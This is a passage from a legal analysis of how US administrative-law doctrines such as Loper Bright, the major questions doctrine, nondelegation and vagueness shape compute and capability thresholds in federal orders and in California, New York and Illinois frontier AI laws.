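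*Seven County* also has limits as a precedent. The environmental law in that case requires agencies to study a project's effects but does not forbid even harmful projects. A court might more closely review a finding that takes a product off the market. And when the government has to prove a violation at trial, it may get no deference on the facts. In the export case about Chitron's microchips, an appeals court overturned the convictions because the trial judge had told jurors not to question the State Department's conclusion.

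### How agencies have fared

The Congressional Research Service's *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo and the Future of Agency Interpretations* (2024) expected the decision to matter most in the lower courts, since the Supreme Court had not deferred under *Chevron* since 2016. It suggested that agencies might lose more often there, but that judges could offset this by giving more weight to agency views or by finding more often that Congress had delegated authority to the agency. Predictions of the size of the change were very imprecise. Sohoni quotes the law professor Cass Sunstein, who would be surprised if the rate at which courts invalidate agency action rose by as little as three or four percent, and shocked if it rose by as much as thirty or forty percent.

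In the major rulings of 2025, ATF won in *VanDerStok* and the Surface Transportation Board won in *Seven County*, while the FCC lost on net neutrality. These three prominent cases are weak evidence of how often agencies usually win. Even a full count would be hard to interpret, because it would omit the ambitious rules that agencies abandoned for fear of losing.

Judges also disagree about how much *Loper Bright* changed. In *Lopez*, an immigration case, a Ninth Circuit panel gave weight to the government's reading of a statute. Judge Bumatay wanted the full court to rehear the case and objected that the panel had "favored agency deference rather than the best reading of the statute", according to the Americans for Prosperity Foundation, an advocacy group that shares his view. He expected the decision to govern hundreds of immigration cases and to influence other areas of law. A developer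 suing in California might therefore find that the court gives an agency's reading more weight under *Skidmore* than the language of *Loper Bright* suggests.

Express delegation has given agencies better protection, as the Fifth Circuit's September 2024 decision in *Mayfield v. Department of Labor* shows. Congress exempted workers in an "executive, administrative, or professional capacity" from overtime pay and told the Secretary of Labor to define and delimit those terms. The Secretary's rule exempted most such workers only if they earned at least $684 a week. A Texas restaurant owner argued that the statutory terms describe a person's job, not their pay. The court upheld the rule because Congress had delegated the definition to the Secretary and salary was a sensible indicator of the kind of work a person does.

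The Fifth Circuit also limited the use of such indicators. An agency is replacing the statutory terms, not defining them, if its indicator often gives a different result from the characteristic Congress chose. Two months later, a federal district judge in Texas struck down a newer rule that would have raised the minimum salary to $1,128 a week, finding that it would remove the exemption from millions of workers because of their pay, regardless of their duties.

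Training compute is a proxy for capability, roughly as salary is a proxy for job duties. If Congress told Commerce to define which models can give expert-level help with a weapon, *Mayfield* suggests that Commerce could use a compute figure in the definition. The figure would have to identify mostly the right models. If it covered many large models without that ability, or missed many small ones with it, a developer could argue that Commerce had stopped defining the capability and started regulating something else. Commerce would need to keep checking the figure against test results and change it when the two diverged.

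## Controlling AI models under statutes written for other purposes

Without an AI statute, an agency that wants to control a model has to find the power in a law about something else, such as military supply, exports or national emergencies. These laws use broad verbs like "regulate" and "obtain", which a lawyer can often read to cover an AI model. Under the major questions doctrine, a court may reject that reading even when the words allow it.

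### Coal plants, student loans and tariffs

The Supreme Court first used the major questions doctrine by name in *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022). The Clean Air Act tells the EPA to base its limits for power plants on the "best system of emission reduction". The EPA had read this to include shifting electricity generation from coal to cleaner sources. The Court agreed that "system" could literally mean that, but did not believe Congress would delegate such an important decision in such vague words. An agency that claims a power of great economic or political significance must show "clear congressional authorization" for it. The Court later applied the same reasoning to the cancellation of $430 billion in student loans.

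The major questions doctrine affects only how courts read a statute, and cannot void one. But it is harder on agencies than the ordinary reading that *Loper Bright* requires, because an agency can lose even with a plausible interpretation. In *Defining “Frontier AI”*, Van Arsdale and Frazier (2023) thought a definition of the term could plausibly count as a major question in some settings, and that an agency could face a court challenge if it issued one without authorization from Congress.

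The U.S. Supreme Court's decision in *Learning Resources, Inc. v. Trump* (2026) left the doctrine's strength in doubt. The International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977 (IEEPA) lets the President "regulate" importation after declaring an emergency. President Trump used it to impose tariffs of at least 10% on nearly all trading partners and, for a time, 145% on most Chinese goods. Six justices held that the statute did not authorize tariffs but disagreed about why.

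Chief Justice Roberts, with Justices Gorsuch and Barrett, relied partly on the major questions doctrine. No president had used the statute to impose tariffs in its half century of existence, the sums were larger than in any earlier major questions case, and Congress had set limits whenever it clearly delegated tariff power. Justices Kagan, Sotomayor and Jackson thought ordinary statutory interpretation was enough. All six agreed that the statute, on an ordinary reading, did not authorize tariffs. It lists nine verbs but never mentions duties, and the government could not name any law in which a power to "regulate" includes a power to tax.

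The government had asked for two exceptions, one for emergency statutes and one for foreign affairs. Roberts rejected the first outright, noting that dozens of IEEPA emergencies were still in force, including one declared over the Iranian hostage crisis more than forty years earlier. He rejected the second only for tariffs, because the Constitution gives the power to impose them to Congress alone in peacetime. He accepted that Congress may want to give the President flexibility in many national security matters, and left open how to treat other powers that affect foreign affairs. Justice Kavanaugh, dissenting with Justices Thomas and Alito, would have made the foreign affairs exception.

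The Regulatory Review's *The Tariff Case and the Major Questions Doctrine* (2026) concludes that the doctrine now looks "more tenuous". That seems right for foreign affairs, since only three justices relied on the doctrine in the tariff case. The conclusion is less clear for domestic rules, because the dissenters objected to the doctrine's use in foreign affairs, and Kavanaugh had spoken well of it a year earlier in *Consumers' Research*. A company challenging a purely domestic AI rule might still find six votes for the doctrine. If the government can present the rule as a matter of national security, the company would do better to argue from the statute's ordinary meaning, as the whole majority did in the tariff case.

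### Reports under the Defense Production Act

The Defense Production Act of 1950 is meant to keep American industry able to supply the military. In September 2024 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs the Commerce Department's export controls, proposed using the act to collect regular reports from AI developers, as President Biden's executive order had directed.

The proposal, published in the Federal Register (2024), relied on a clause that lets the President require reports from "any person" as "necessary or appropriate, in his discretion" to administer the Act. The clause expressly covers studies of whether American industry can support national defense. BIS reasoned that makers of military equipment, surveillance devices and security software already use AI and will need the most advanced models. It concluded that the government had to know who was building such models,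 whether the models were reliable and whether an enemy could steal or misuse them.

A company would have had to notify BIS each quarter if it was conducting a training run of more than 10^26 operations, or planned one within six months. The same duty would have applied to companies with very large computing clusters. BIS would then have sent questions about security, ownership of the model's weights and the results of red-team tests, in which testers try to make a model misbehave. BIS specifically wanted results on biological weapons, software vulnerabilities and self-replication. The company would have had 30 days to answer.

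The proposed rule also repeated the executive order's capability definition of a "dual-use foundation model", but that definition did not trigger the notice. A company whose model crossed the compute threshold would still have had to notify BIS, even if it thought the model harmless. The definition mattered only at the next step, when the company had to answer questions. Most of these concerned dual-use foundation models, so a company might have had to decide whether it had one before it could answer.

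A developer could have objected that this was safety regulation presented as a supply survey. BIS describes its usual surveys as covering employment, supply chains, finances and production. A test of whether a model helps terrorists obtain a pathogen has little to do with whether a factory can deliver tanks. BIS had already said that it needed such results to judge whether the defense industry required investment to counter the danger. That link is possible, but similar reasoning could justify continuous reporting by almost any industry that sells something an enemy might misuse. The reporting also had no end date for companies that kept training large models, and the list of topics was open-ended.

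The major questions doctrine would have been a weak basis for this objection. BIS estimated that at most 15 companies exceeded the thresholds and that the survey would take 5,000 hours a year, or about 330 hours for each of 15 companies. That burden is trivial compared with the $430 billion in student loans at issue in Biden v. Nebraska. The ordinary meaning of the clause also favored BIS, since it includes the words "require such reports". The proposal probably had a better than even chance in court. An order to withhold a model would have had almost no chance under the same clause, because all of its verbs concern gathering information.

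The Bureau of Industry and Security (2024) took comments on its proposed AI reporting rule until October 11, 2024, but had not finished the rule when President Trump revoked the underlying executive order. No court therefore had to decide whether the Defense Production Act authorized the rule. The revocation did not change the Act, so a later president could try to use it for the same purpose.

### Pre-release testing in 2026

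In June 2026 Trump signed an order that relies on a capability threshold. The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), Executive Order 14409, directs agencies to build a classified process for measuring how well models can carry out cyber operations. The director of the National Security Agency sets the threshold, and a model that reaches it is a "covered frontier model".

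The order attaches no duty to that label. Developers may ask the government whether a model under development qualifies, and may give the government access to the model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners. An earlier plan had allowed 90 days, according to Mondaq's *New Executive Order Sets Voluntary Framework for AI Oversight and Cybersecurity*. The order states that nothing in its section on model deployment authorizes a mandatory license or permit for new models. An article in Just Security points out that the order could not lawfully have created one anyway, because it cites no statute that would support such a requirement.

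Officials finished the detailed framework in early August, and leading AI companies agreed to it at a White House meeting. The administration has kept it private, and it was still unpublished in mid-October, according to Conner's *The Many Open Questions* (2026). Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy* (2026) reported that the public and much of the industry did not know which models were included or what the thresholds were. The threshold is classified, and the government shares it with developers and researchers only "as appropriate", according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026).

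No penalty depends on the secret threshold, so a developer has no vagueness claim. If one did, the secrecy would be an extreme failure of fair notice. The testing agreements between developers and the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation are also voluntary (Davis Wright Tremaine, 2026). They cover cyber, biological and chemical risks, and the arrangement began under Biden.

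Developers may not feel free to refuse a government request to limit a release. On June 26 OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners, and said the government had asked it to. The administration cleared a broad launch in July. Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026) argues that such requests amount to licensing without authority from Congress, because companies have seen what can happen to a developer that displeases the government. The think tank is a firm critic of Trump, but OpenAI's statement supports its account of the request. The major questions doctrine does little to limit this kind of pressure. It restricts what an agency may require, and a company that agrees to wait has no order to challenge unless it can prove that the request was really a command.

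### The letter to Anthropic

The government did issue one binding order. On June 12, ten days after Trump signed the executive order, Commerce told Anthropic to deny all foreign nationals, wherever they were, access to its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models. Anthropic responded by withdrawing both models from everyone.

The Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* describes the order as an "is informed" letter, which lets BIS tell a specific company that it now needs a license for a certain kind of export. The letter cited a regulation on military-intelligence users from certain countries, including Russia and China, yet it restricted foreigners from every country. It also cited a statute that allows interim controls on emerging technology essential to national security.

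That statute helps Commerce because it shows that Congress expected the government to control technologies it could not yet name, but it doesn't settle whether answering a user's question is an export. Under Commerce's rules, sharing controlled technology with a foreigner inside the United States counts as an export only if the company "releases" it. A Fable user sees an answer on a screen and never receives the weights or the source code. BIS has said that potential access to technology is not by itself a release, and has treated cloud computing as a service outside these rules.

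Commerce could reply that users can copy much of a model's ability by training another model on its answers. This practice, called distillation, is a real concern that Anthropic has often warned about. But the same rules exclude object code, the machine-readable form of a program, from this type of export, even though a skilled engineer can partly reconstruct the source code from it. The Review calls Commerce's theory "a considerable stretch".

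Commerce might have had a stronger legal basis if it had kept the Biden administration's January 2025 rule, which added a control on the weights of certain advanced models. In May 2025 Commerce announced that it was rescinding the rule and told officials not to enforce it (Thompson Hine, *Commerce Rescinds Biden Administration’s AI Diffusion Rule*, 2025). So in June 2026 the export control list had no ready category for a model. Even the old category would have covered the weights, which Anthropic was not handing over.

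A challenger could also invoke the major questions doctrine, arguing that the government had never used export law this way and that withdrawing a leading product worldwide is a major matter. After *Learning Resources*, this would be a supporting argument at most. Export controls are closer to the President's own powers than tariffs are, and the three dissenters in that case would probably not apply the doctrine at all. The better argument, raised in a lawsuit filed on June 23, is about the meaning of "release."

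Before the letter, Commerce had not said how capable a model had to be before it could not be offered to foreigners, so Anthropic could not have checked in advance whether Fable was too capable. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* criticized the decision as arbitrary, saying it was apparently triggered by a report from Amazon about a jailbreak, a way around the model's safeguards, rather than by a formal test or an agreed standard.

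### An agency that changes its measure after ten years

Even a statute written for AI can become outdated as the technology changes. *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"* describes a hypothetical in which Congress requires licenses for frontier models and tells BIS to define the "technical conditions" that qualify a model as frontier, and to "update as needed on a regular basis". BIS chooses a compute threshold and adjusts it regularly. Ten years later, developers invent a new kind of system that reaches the most advanced capabilities with little training compute. BIS replaces the compute threshold with a capability threshold, and a newly covered developer sues.

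The developer would say that BIS has claimed a new power. For ten years "technical conditions" meant something a company could calculate before training began, but now it means the result of a test that BIS designs and scores, often after the company has spent its money. The rule also reaches companies that never needed a license before, perhaps including university laboratories and startups without large data centers. If the new systems are valuable, deciding who may release them has great economic significance. The developer would add that Congress could have written "capabilities" but did not. The Institute thinks a court inclined against regulation might accept this argument and find the general instruction to define the term too unclear to support a broader licensing system based on less objective criteria.

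BIS would answer that Congress wrote "update as needed" because it knew it could not predict the technology. Justice Kagan made this argument in her *West Virginia* dissent, writing that without flexibility, scientific developments "would soon render the Clean Air Act obsolete". But adjusting a number is sometimes not enough. American export controls on supercomputers once relied on theoretical operations per second. Regulators kept raising the figure until the measure stopped working, and the controls were then largely ineffective for several years. Tech Policy Press' *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* warns that compute can fail as a measure in a similar way.

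Kagan was dissenting, so BIS would need to distinguish *West Virginia* as well as quote her, and it could do so fairly well. The EPA had moved from making plants cleaner to changing which plants supplied the country's power, and the President had turned a power to regulate imports into a power to tax them. BIS would still be licensing frontier models, as Congress told it to, and would have changed only how it identifies them.

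Comparing a capability threshold with the alternative, a lower compute threshold, also helps BIS. If the new systems needed only 10^23 operations to train, BIS could keep measuring compute and lower its threshold to that figure, which nobody could call a new type of condition. But OpenAI's GPT-3, from 2020, used about three times as much compute, so the lower threshold would require licenses for a huge number of models with no dangerous ability. A capability threshold would burden far fewer companies, so it would be odd to call it the greater claim of power, although the developer could fairly say that it leaves more to the agency's judgment.

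BIS seems to have the better case on this wording, but it could still lose. Its case would be stronger if the statute also defined capability, as Biden's order did, because the "technical conditions" would then plainly be a means of finding capable models. It would also be stronger if BIS had said from the start that compute was a temporary proxy, since a court could then weigh ten years of consistent explanation. Congress could avoid most of the dispute by adding a few words, as the AI Incident Reporting Act does when it authorizes "capability or other thresholds". A developer could hardly argue under that wording that Congress did not foresee a move from compute to capability.

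## Which limits bind state AI laws

Three states have enacted frontier AI laws: California, New York and Illinois (AEI, *Regulating the Frontier*, 2026). Of the three federal limits, only vagueness applies to these laws, through the Fourteenth Amendment. Within days of *Loper Bright*, Hyperdimensional's *What Overruling Chevron Means for AI* noted that the end of *Chevron* had "little to no bearing" on SB 1047 because it was a state bill.

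The Constitution mostly lets each state decide how to divide power among its branches, though due process sets a limit. In *Eubank v. City of Richmond* (1912), the Supreme Court struck down an ordinance that let the owners of two-thirds of the property on a street decide how far back from the street their neighbors had to build. A state that let one AI company write binding rules for its rivals would risk having that law struck down too, but none of the three states does this.

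A developer can still use a state's own rules on delegation and deference against a state agency. How useful they are depends on how much power over the thresholds the legislature gave the agency.

### California

In *Yamaha Corp. of America v. State Board of Equalization* (1998), Yamaha disputed a tax on instruments it had given away to promote its brand. The tax board relied on short published summaries of its lawyers' opinions. A lower court treated the summaries almost as binding, and the California Supreme Court reversed.

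If the legislature has given an agency power to make law, a California court asks only whether a rule is within that power and reasonably necessary to carry out the statute. If the agency has merely interpreted a statute, the court decides the meaning independently and gives the agency's view weight depending on context. The view gets more weight if the text is technical or involves questions of fact and policy, if senior officials considered the view carefully, or if the agency has held it consistently. This approach is close to *Skidmore*, so California judges were already reviewing agency interpretations much as *Loper Bright* now requires federal judges to.

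Under California's delegation test, which comes from *Kugler v. Yocum* (1968), the legislature must make the basic policy choice and give enough direction or protection to ensure that others carry it out properly. Alhambra firefighters had proposed an ordinance that would pay them at least the average of what the city and county of Los Angeles paid. Opponents objected that this let Los Angeles set Alhambra's wages. The court allowed it because the ordinance itself settled the fundamental policy and Los Angeles had its own reasons not to overpay.

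These rules have little to apply to in SB 53. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), an analysis of the nearly final bill, describes only one power to issue regulations on frontier models, which lets the Office of Emergency Services designate federal laws, regulations or guidance documents that meet specified conditions. Nobody can issue a binding definition of "expert-level assistance".

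If the office published a guide to the phrase anyway, a court would weigh it under *Yamaha*. The technical subject would count in the guide's favor, but an office that mainly handles disasters could not claim much experience in testing models. An interpretation that the attorney general first offered in a lawsuit against a developer would carry even less weight.

The state's Department of Technology must recommend each year whether to update the definitions of "frontier model", "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer", with the first report due by January 1, 2027. These definitions contain the compute and revenue thresholds. The capability wording, which developers are most likely to dispute, is in the definition of "catastrophic risk", which the department has no duty to review. Only the legislature can act on the recommendations. An earlier draft let the attorney general adjust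 the definition of a developer by regulation, which would probably have been valid under *Kugler* if the statute had stated the purpose of the adjustments.

### New York

New York's courts defer to agencies more than California's do, but only on some questions. In *Kurcsics v. Merchants Mutual Insurance Co.* (1980), the Court of Appeals, the state's highest court, said judges should accept an agency's rational reading of a statute when it depends on knowing how an industry operates or on evaluating factual data. They owe the agency no deference when the question is purely one of reading the statute. The parties disagreed over whether the law capped monthly payments for lost wages after a car accident at $800 or $1,000. The court rejected the insurance superintendent's answer because the question required only reading the statute. The superintendent's department is now part of the Department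 of Financial Services, which houses the new AI office.

New York also has a test for when an agency has gone beyond filling in details. In *Boreali v. Axelrod* (1987), the state's Public Health Council had restricted smoking in many indoor public places under a very general power over public health. The Court of Appeals struck the rules down, and four circumstances together persuaded it:

- The Council had balanced health against cost and convenience on its own, with exemptions for places such as bars that had nothing to do with health.
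- It had written a complete set of rules without legislative guidance.
- The legislature had debated the subject repeatedly and failed to agree.
- Writing the rules had not required special expertise in public health.

In 2014, the court applied *Boreali* to a New York City Board of Health rule that barred restaurants, cinemas and some other sellers from serving sugary drinks in containers larger than 16 ounces. It held, by four votes to two, that the board had made a policy choice that belonged to the City Council, because the choice required weighing health against economic cost and personal freedom. A precise number such as 16 ounces avoids vagueness by giving businesses fair notice, but it does not give an agency the authority to set the limit.

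Agencies also win under *Boreali*. In 2018 the court upheld the city's flu vaccination requirement for young children in daycare, partly because the board had specific authority over vaccination.

### What New York's new office can do

Governor Hochul signed the final RAISE Act on March 27, 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The Act's office, DIGIT (Digital Innovation, Governance, Integrity and Trust), has the widest powers of the three state agencies. *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1429* (Public.Law, 2026) lets the office adopt rules "to implement the provisions of this article as needed".

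DIGIT cannot change the compute threshold. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* fixes it at 10^26 operations and requires DIGIT to include any recommended updates to the law in a yearly report, starting in 2028. New York courts would not defer to a rule that lowered the threshold to 10^25, because it would contradict the statute.

A rule explaining "expert-level assistance" would be much easier to defend. The legislature has already chosen the harm to prevent and set minimums for casualties and damage, so DIGIT would be adding detail to an existing policy. Comparing models with human specialists also takes technical knowledge. DIGIT would be safest if it stuck to that comparison and did not consider the industry's costs when defining the term, because weighing economic costs against public health counted against the agencies in the smoking and soda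 cases.

DIGIT could probably use the rule to define "expert-level" for deciding whether an incident is reportable, but it could not easily replace the thresholds that each large developer sets in its own framework.

If a developer challenged the definition, the court's deference to DIGIT would depend on which part the developer attacked. A court would decide for itself whether "expert" means a typical specialist or a leading one, since that looks like a pure question of statutory interpretation. But deciding whether a score of 71% on a pathogen test matches a typical specialist involves evaluating data, so the court would accept DIGIT's answer if it was rational. A developer could be worse off on that question in New York than under *Loper Bright*, where it is still unsettled who decides.

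Another sentence in the rulemaking clause may matter more in practice. DIGIT "may consider additional reporting or publication requirements" if it decides they would promote safety and transparency. A developer could argue that this lets DIGIT consider requirements but not impose them. DIGIT would answer that an agency needs no statute to consider a requirement, so the sentence must let it act. DIGIT seems to have the better argument, although a court would give its reading no special weight. If DIGIT is right, it could require developers to report their results on a named test without deciding what score counts as expert-level.

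*Boreali* would be a serious obstacle to any rule that goes beyond reporting and transparency. When announcing DIGIT's first full-time hire in September, Hochul suggested that the state could look into safeguards like an AI "kill switch" (Spangler, 2026, *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*). The Act doesn't mention a shutdown capability, so DIGIT would have no guidance from the legislature if it required one by rule. A rule against releasing dangerous models would be even harder to defend. The RAISE Act as passed in 2025 banned deployment that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but the legislature removed that ban in the 2026 amendment, so DIGIT could hardly claim that restoring it was just filling in a detail of the statute.

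DIGIT's inexperience might also weaken its claim to deference. It opened its registration portal on November 10, and the attorney general announced a separate enforcement unit a week later, as EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026) reported. The attorney general brings most penalty cases. If that unit read "expert-level" more broadly than DIGIT, which administers the Act, a developer being sued could cite DIGIT's narrower reading in its defense.

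### Illinois

The leading Illinois case on delegation, *Stofer v. Motor Vehicle Casualty Co.* (1977), also concerned insurance. A statute told the state's Director of Insurance to write a standard fire policy, and the resulting policy gave customers twelve months to sue. A customer who sued too late argued that the legislature had given away its power. The Illinois Supreme Court upheld the statute but required the legislature to identify the persons and activities an agency may regulate, the harm it should prevent, and the general means it may use.

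The court was strictest about defining who is covered, which the legislature must do as far as is practical. The legislature can describe the harm more broadly. This standard is more demanding than the federal "intelligible principle" test.

Illinois courts give substantial weight to an agency's reading of an ambiguous statute it administers, but they decide for themselves whether the reading is right. In *Hadley v. Illinois Department of Corrections* (2007), the state supreme court rejected a prison rule that charged medical fees to inmates whom the statute exempted as indigent.

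The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, enacted as SB 315, easily meets the *Stofer* requirements. It sets the compute and revenue thresholds itself and defines catastrophic risk in the same words as New York's law. Under the Act, the Illinois Emergency Management Agency and Office of Homeland Security receives reports and collects fees but has no general power to make rules about frontier models. The agency's first report recommending changes to the law is not due until January 1, 2029. A separate bill, the *AI Safety Measures Act*, would have had the state's technology department review the definitions and standards, but it stalled in the Senate in May 2026.

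The agency has one power that could change a developer's duties. It must list on its website any federal laws, regulations or guidance documents that are at least roughly equivalent to the Illinois requirements and include independent audits. A developer that chooses to follow a listed federal standard counts as complying with the state Act to the extent that it meets that standard, and violates the Act if it falls short. A federal agency could then change that developer's state duties by revising a guidance document. The developer would have little ground to complain, since it opted in, and the state agency must update its guidance if a standard no longer qualifies. New York has a similar arrangement, but only for incident reports, and its office must name the federal standard in a regulation.

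From 2028, Illinois will also require large developers to hire an independent auditor every year to report on whether they have substantially complied. This private auditor's findings are not binding, because only the attorney general can sue for penalties.

*Stofer* would matter much more if Illinois copied the federal AI Incident Reporting Act and told an agency to set "capability or other thresholds" for coverage. A developer could argue that the legislature had left the agency to decide whom to regulate. The state would reply that nobody can list dangerous models in advance, so the legislature had done all that was practical. Illinois's current Act would weaken that reply because it already defines coverage with two numbers.

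| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who can change the compute and revenue thresholds | The legislature | The legislature | The legislature |
| Who must recommend changes | Department of Technology, by January 2027 | DIGIT, from 2028 | Emergency Management Agency, by January 2029 |
| Agency power to make binding rules on capability wording | None | Probably, for reportable incidents | None |
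| Weight of an agency's reading | Depends on context | High on technical questions, none on pure reading | Substantial, but not binding |

### States that have ended deference

If a fourth state copied New York's office, its courts might not defer to that office as New York's courts would. Florida voters amended their constitution in 2018 to forbid judges from deferring to agencies' readings of statutes. Legislatures have ended or sharply limited deference in Arizona (2018), Tennessee (2022), Idaho, Indiana and Nebraska (2024), and Kentucky and Texas (2025). State supreme courts did so in Wisconsin and Mississippi (2018), Arkansas (2020) and Ohio (2022). Many of these changes came before *Loper Bright*.

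In those states, an agency that merely interpreted "expert-level" would have to persuade the judge that its reading was best. A legislature that wanted the agency's definition to hold would do better to expressly direct the agency to write one, subject to the state's own delegation rules.

### When a federal judge reads the law first

The first ruling on a state capability threshold may well come from a federal court, since xAI, NetChoice and YouTube all brought their vagueness claims there. But under *Pennhurst State School & Hospital v. Halderman* (1984), a federal court may not order state officials to obey state law. A developer that thinks a DIGIT rule is both vague and beyond the office's power under *Boreali* could therefore ask a federal judge to block it as vague, but would normally have to make the *Boreali* argument in state court.

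If no state court has interpreted a phrase, a federal judge has to predict how the state's highest court would read it, and should use that state's methods. The judge might therefore owe some deference to DIGIT, despite owing none to the Department of Commerce.

A federal judge may adopt a narrow reading to save a state law only if the wording readily supports it. In *Virginia v. American Booksellers Association* (1988), booksellers challenged a Virginia law against displaying sexual material where children could look through it. The state's attorney general offered a narrow interpretation. The Supreme Court would not treat it as settled because it did not bind the state's courts or local prosecutors, and sent questions about the law to the Virginia Supreme Court. A similar interpretation would carry more weight under the AI laws, which leave most or all penalty suits to the attorney general.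 But a later attorney general could abandon it unless a court had already adopted it.

A federal court can send a question about state law to the state's highest court, a step called certification, but an answer can take years. A New York law barred shops from imposing a "surcharge" on customers who paid by credit card. In 2013 a federal district judge found that the law violated free speech and was too vague. The federal appeals court read the law differently and reversed. In *Expressions Hair Design v. Schneiderman* (2017), the U.S. Supreme Court accepted the appeals court's reading of how the law applied to the pricing at issue, rejected the vagueness claim on that basis and sent the speech question back. New York's Court of Appeals did not explain the law until 2018, when it said that a shop charging more for credit had to post the full credit card price in dollars and cents.

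The highest courts of California, New York and Illinois take certified questions from federal appeals courts but not from federal district judges. A federal district judge who was asked to block SB 53 would therefore have to guess how California's courts would read "expert-level". The judge's ruling would not bind California's appellate courts, which could later read the phrase differently. A narrower reading could save a law that the judge had found too vague, while a broader one could expose a developer that had relied on the ruling to liability.

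## Whether legal limits have pushed drafters toward numbers

All three state frontier AI laws use a compute threshold to decide which models they cover, although legislators are worried about what the models can do. It is partly true that capability wording invites lawsuits and that using a number removes that risk. But the drafting record offers only modest evidence that drafters chose a number for this reason, because they usually gave other reasons and some of their edits made the wording less clear.

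### What a number fixes

The main legal risk of capability wording is that a court might throw out a fine against a developer whose model is close to a threshold the law doesn't define. A number in the coverage clause avoids most of the dispute over whether the law covers the model.

Even a numerical threshold has to be defined in words, which can leave room for judgment. From June 2024, California's SB 1047 covered only models that cost more than $100 million to train, at the average market price of cloud computing "as reasonably assessed by the developer". A company that owns its chips pays no market price, so it would have to estimate one. Two honest developers could value the same training run at $95 million and $105 million, putting it on different sides of the threshold.

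A numeric threshold does less to resolve nondelegation concerns. If an agency sets the number, the legislature has still delegated that choice. The Supreme Court has also refused to require a numeric cap, even for charges that resemble taxes.

Legal caution also doesn't explain why drafters picked compute. A passing score on a named test would be about as clear a threshold as 10^26 operations and would measure something closer to the danger, but none of these laws uses one.

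### SB 1047 from words to numbers

State Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote both SB 1047 and SB 53, first combined the two approaches. The April 8 version of the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations and models trained with enough compute to match the performance of a 10^26 model of 2024. Before training a covered model, a developer had to decide whether it could rule out a "hazardous capability", defined as an ability to enable mass casualties with a weapon, $500 million of damage from cyberattacks or autonomous crime, or a comparable threat, in a way that would be "significantly more difficult" without such a model. To clear the model, the developer had to rule out even the possibility that the model might come close to that ability, and certify this conclusion under penalty of perjury.

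The perjury clause gave opponents a good legal argument, since courts require criminal laws to be clearer than other laws. CalChamber, the state's chamber of commerce, mentioned potential criminal liability when it called the requirements vague and impractical. Dozens of business groups called the standards "incredibly vague", according to California Insider's *California Bill to Regulate Artificial Intelligence Heats Up AI Debate*. But the definition was clearer than SB 53 on one test condition. It included abilities that appeared only after outside experts had modified the model to demonstrate them, while SB 53 doesn't specify whether those count.

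The best evidence for the legal explanation is the Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 1047* (2024), an analysis written for a hearing that April. It found that the equivalent-performance clause "suffers from a lack of clarity", and the committee asked who would determine which benchmarks were commonly used. The analysis also called other language "arguably overly vague", partly because so many definitions and standards used the word "reasonable". The committee wanted clear direction for developers and enforceable standards for prosecutors. Those are the two concerns behind the vagueness doctrine, although the committee raised them as drafting problems, not constitutional ones. Wiener promised to work on these problems.

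By June 5, a $100 million cost test had replaced the equivalent-performance clause. That change fits the legal explanation, but a drafter who wanted only clarity could have named a benchmark and a score. The amendment also reversed the policy. The old clause would have covered cheaper models each year as developers learned to get more from each operation, whereas under the cost test models fall outside the law as computing gets cheaper.

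Wiener gave a different reason for the bill's scope. MultiState's *California Narrows Its Model-Level AI Proposal* quotes him as wanting to focus on "well-resourced developers" of the largest models. Inside Global Tech likewise describes the cost test as a way to exclude small companies.

Later that month, amendments removed the term "hazardous capability" from the bill, which had used it to define "critical harm." The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1047* (2024) explains that describing everything in terms of critical harm would simplify the text. The amendments also abolished an exemption for developers who could show that their model had no hazardous capability. The committee thought it confusing to ask for that judgment before the model existed. It added that the bill already treated models above a certain compute level as inherently risky, so it made little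 sense to exempt some of them.

Fear of delegation does not explain these amendments, because they gave a new state agency the power to change the compute threshold from 2027, which the earlier text had not done. The committee wanted this flexibility because a 10^25 model might one day prove dangerous, or a 10^26 model harmless. The agency had to follow scientific evidence and accepted standards, and it could not change the $100 million figure. The committee also put a five-member board in charge, because the agency would be deciding whom the law covered. These were sensible safeguards for a delegation.

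The same amendments strengthened the bill's most abstract duty. The earlier text required developers to "refrain" from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The committee worried that "refrain" might require only an effort, so it substituted an outright prohibition. The California Legislature's enrolled bill, which lists ten rounds of amendments, used numbers to define which models it covered but still used "unreasonable risk" to determine which ones a company could release. If vagueness had been the main worry, the release ban would have been the first thing to fix, because a violation could bring a penalty of 10% of the cost of the model's computing power.

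Governor Newsom then vetoed the bill, partly because of its numbers. He wrote that a law aimed only at the largest and most expensive models could give the public "a false sense of security", since smaller, specialized models might be just as dangerous. He also objected that the bill took no account of where a system was used. He wanted rules informed by evidence about how capabilities were developing. He did not cite vagueness or delegation as a reason for the veto.

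### What SB 53 lost

The July 2025 draft of SB 53 had a separate definition of "dangerous capability", which included "expert-level assistance" with a weapon and the ability to "conduct or assist in a cyberattack". Starting in 2027, it would also have let the attorney general redefine which developers the law covered. Both provisions were gone by September.

Opponents had criticized the wording as vague, but they also criticized the number, according to letters reprinted by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. The Chamber of Progress, a technology trade group, complained that "catastrophic risk" lacked clear and objective thresholds, yet it recommended a threshold based on capabilities, deployment context and specific uses, which would be far harder to state clearly. A coalition led by CalChamber called the definitions "vague and contradictory" and said compute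 was a flawed proxy that did not reflect what a model can do. These letters were written to weaken the bill, so they are poor evidence of why legislators acted, but they do show that industry was not simply asking for numbers.

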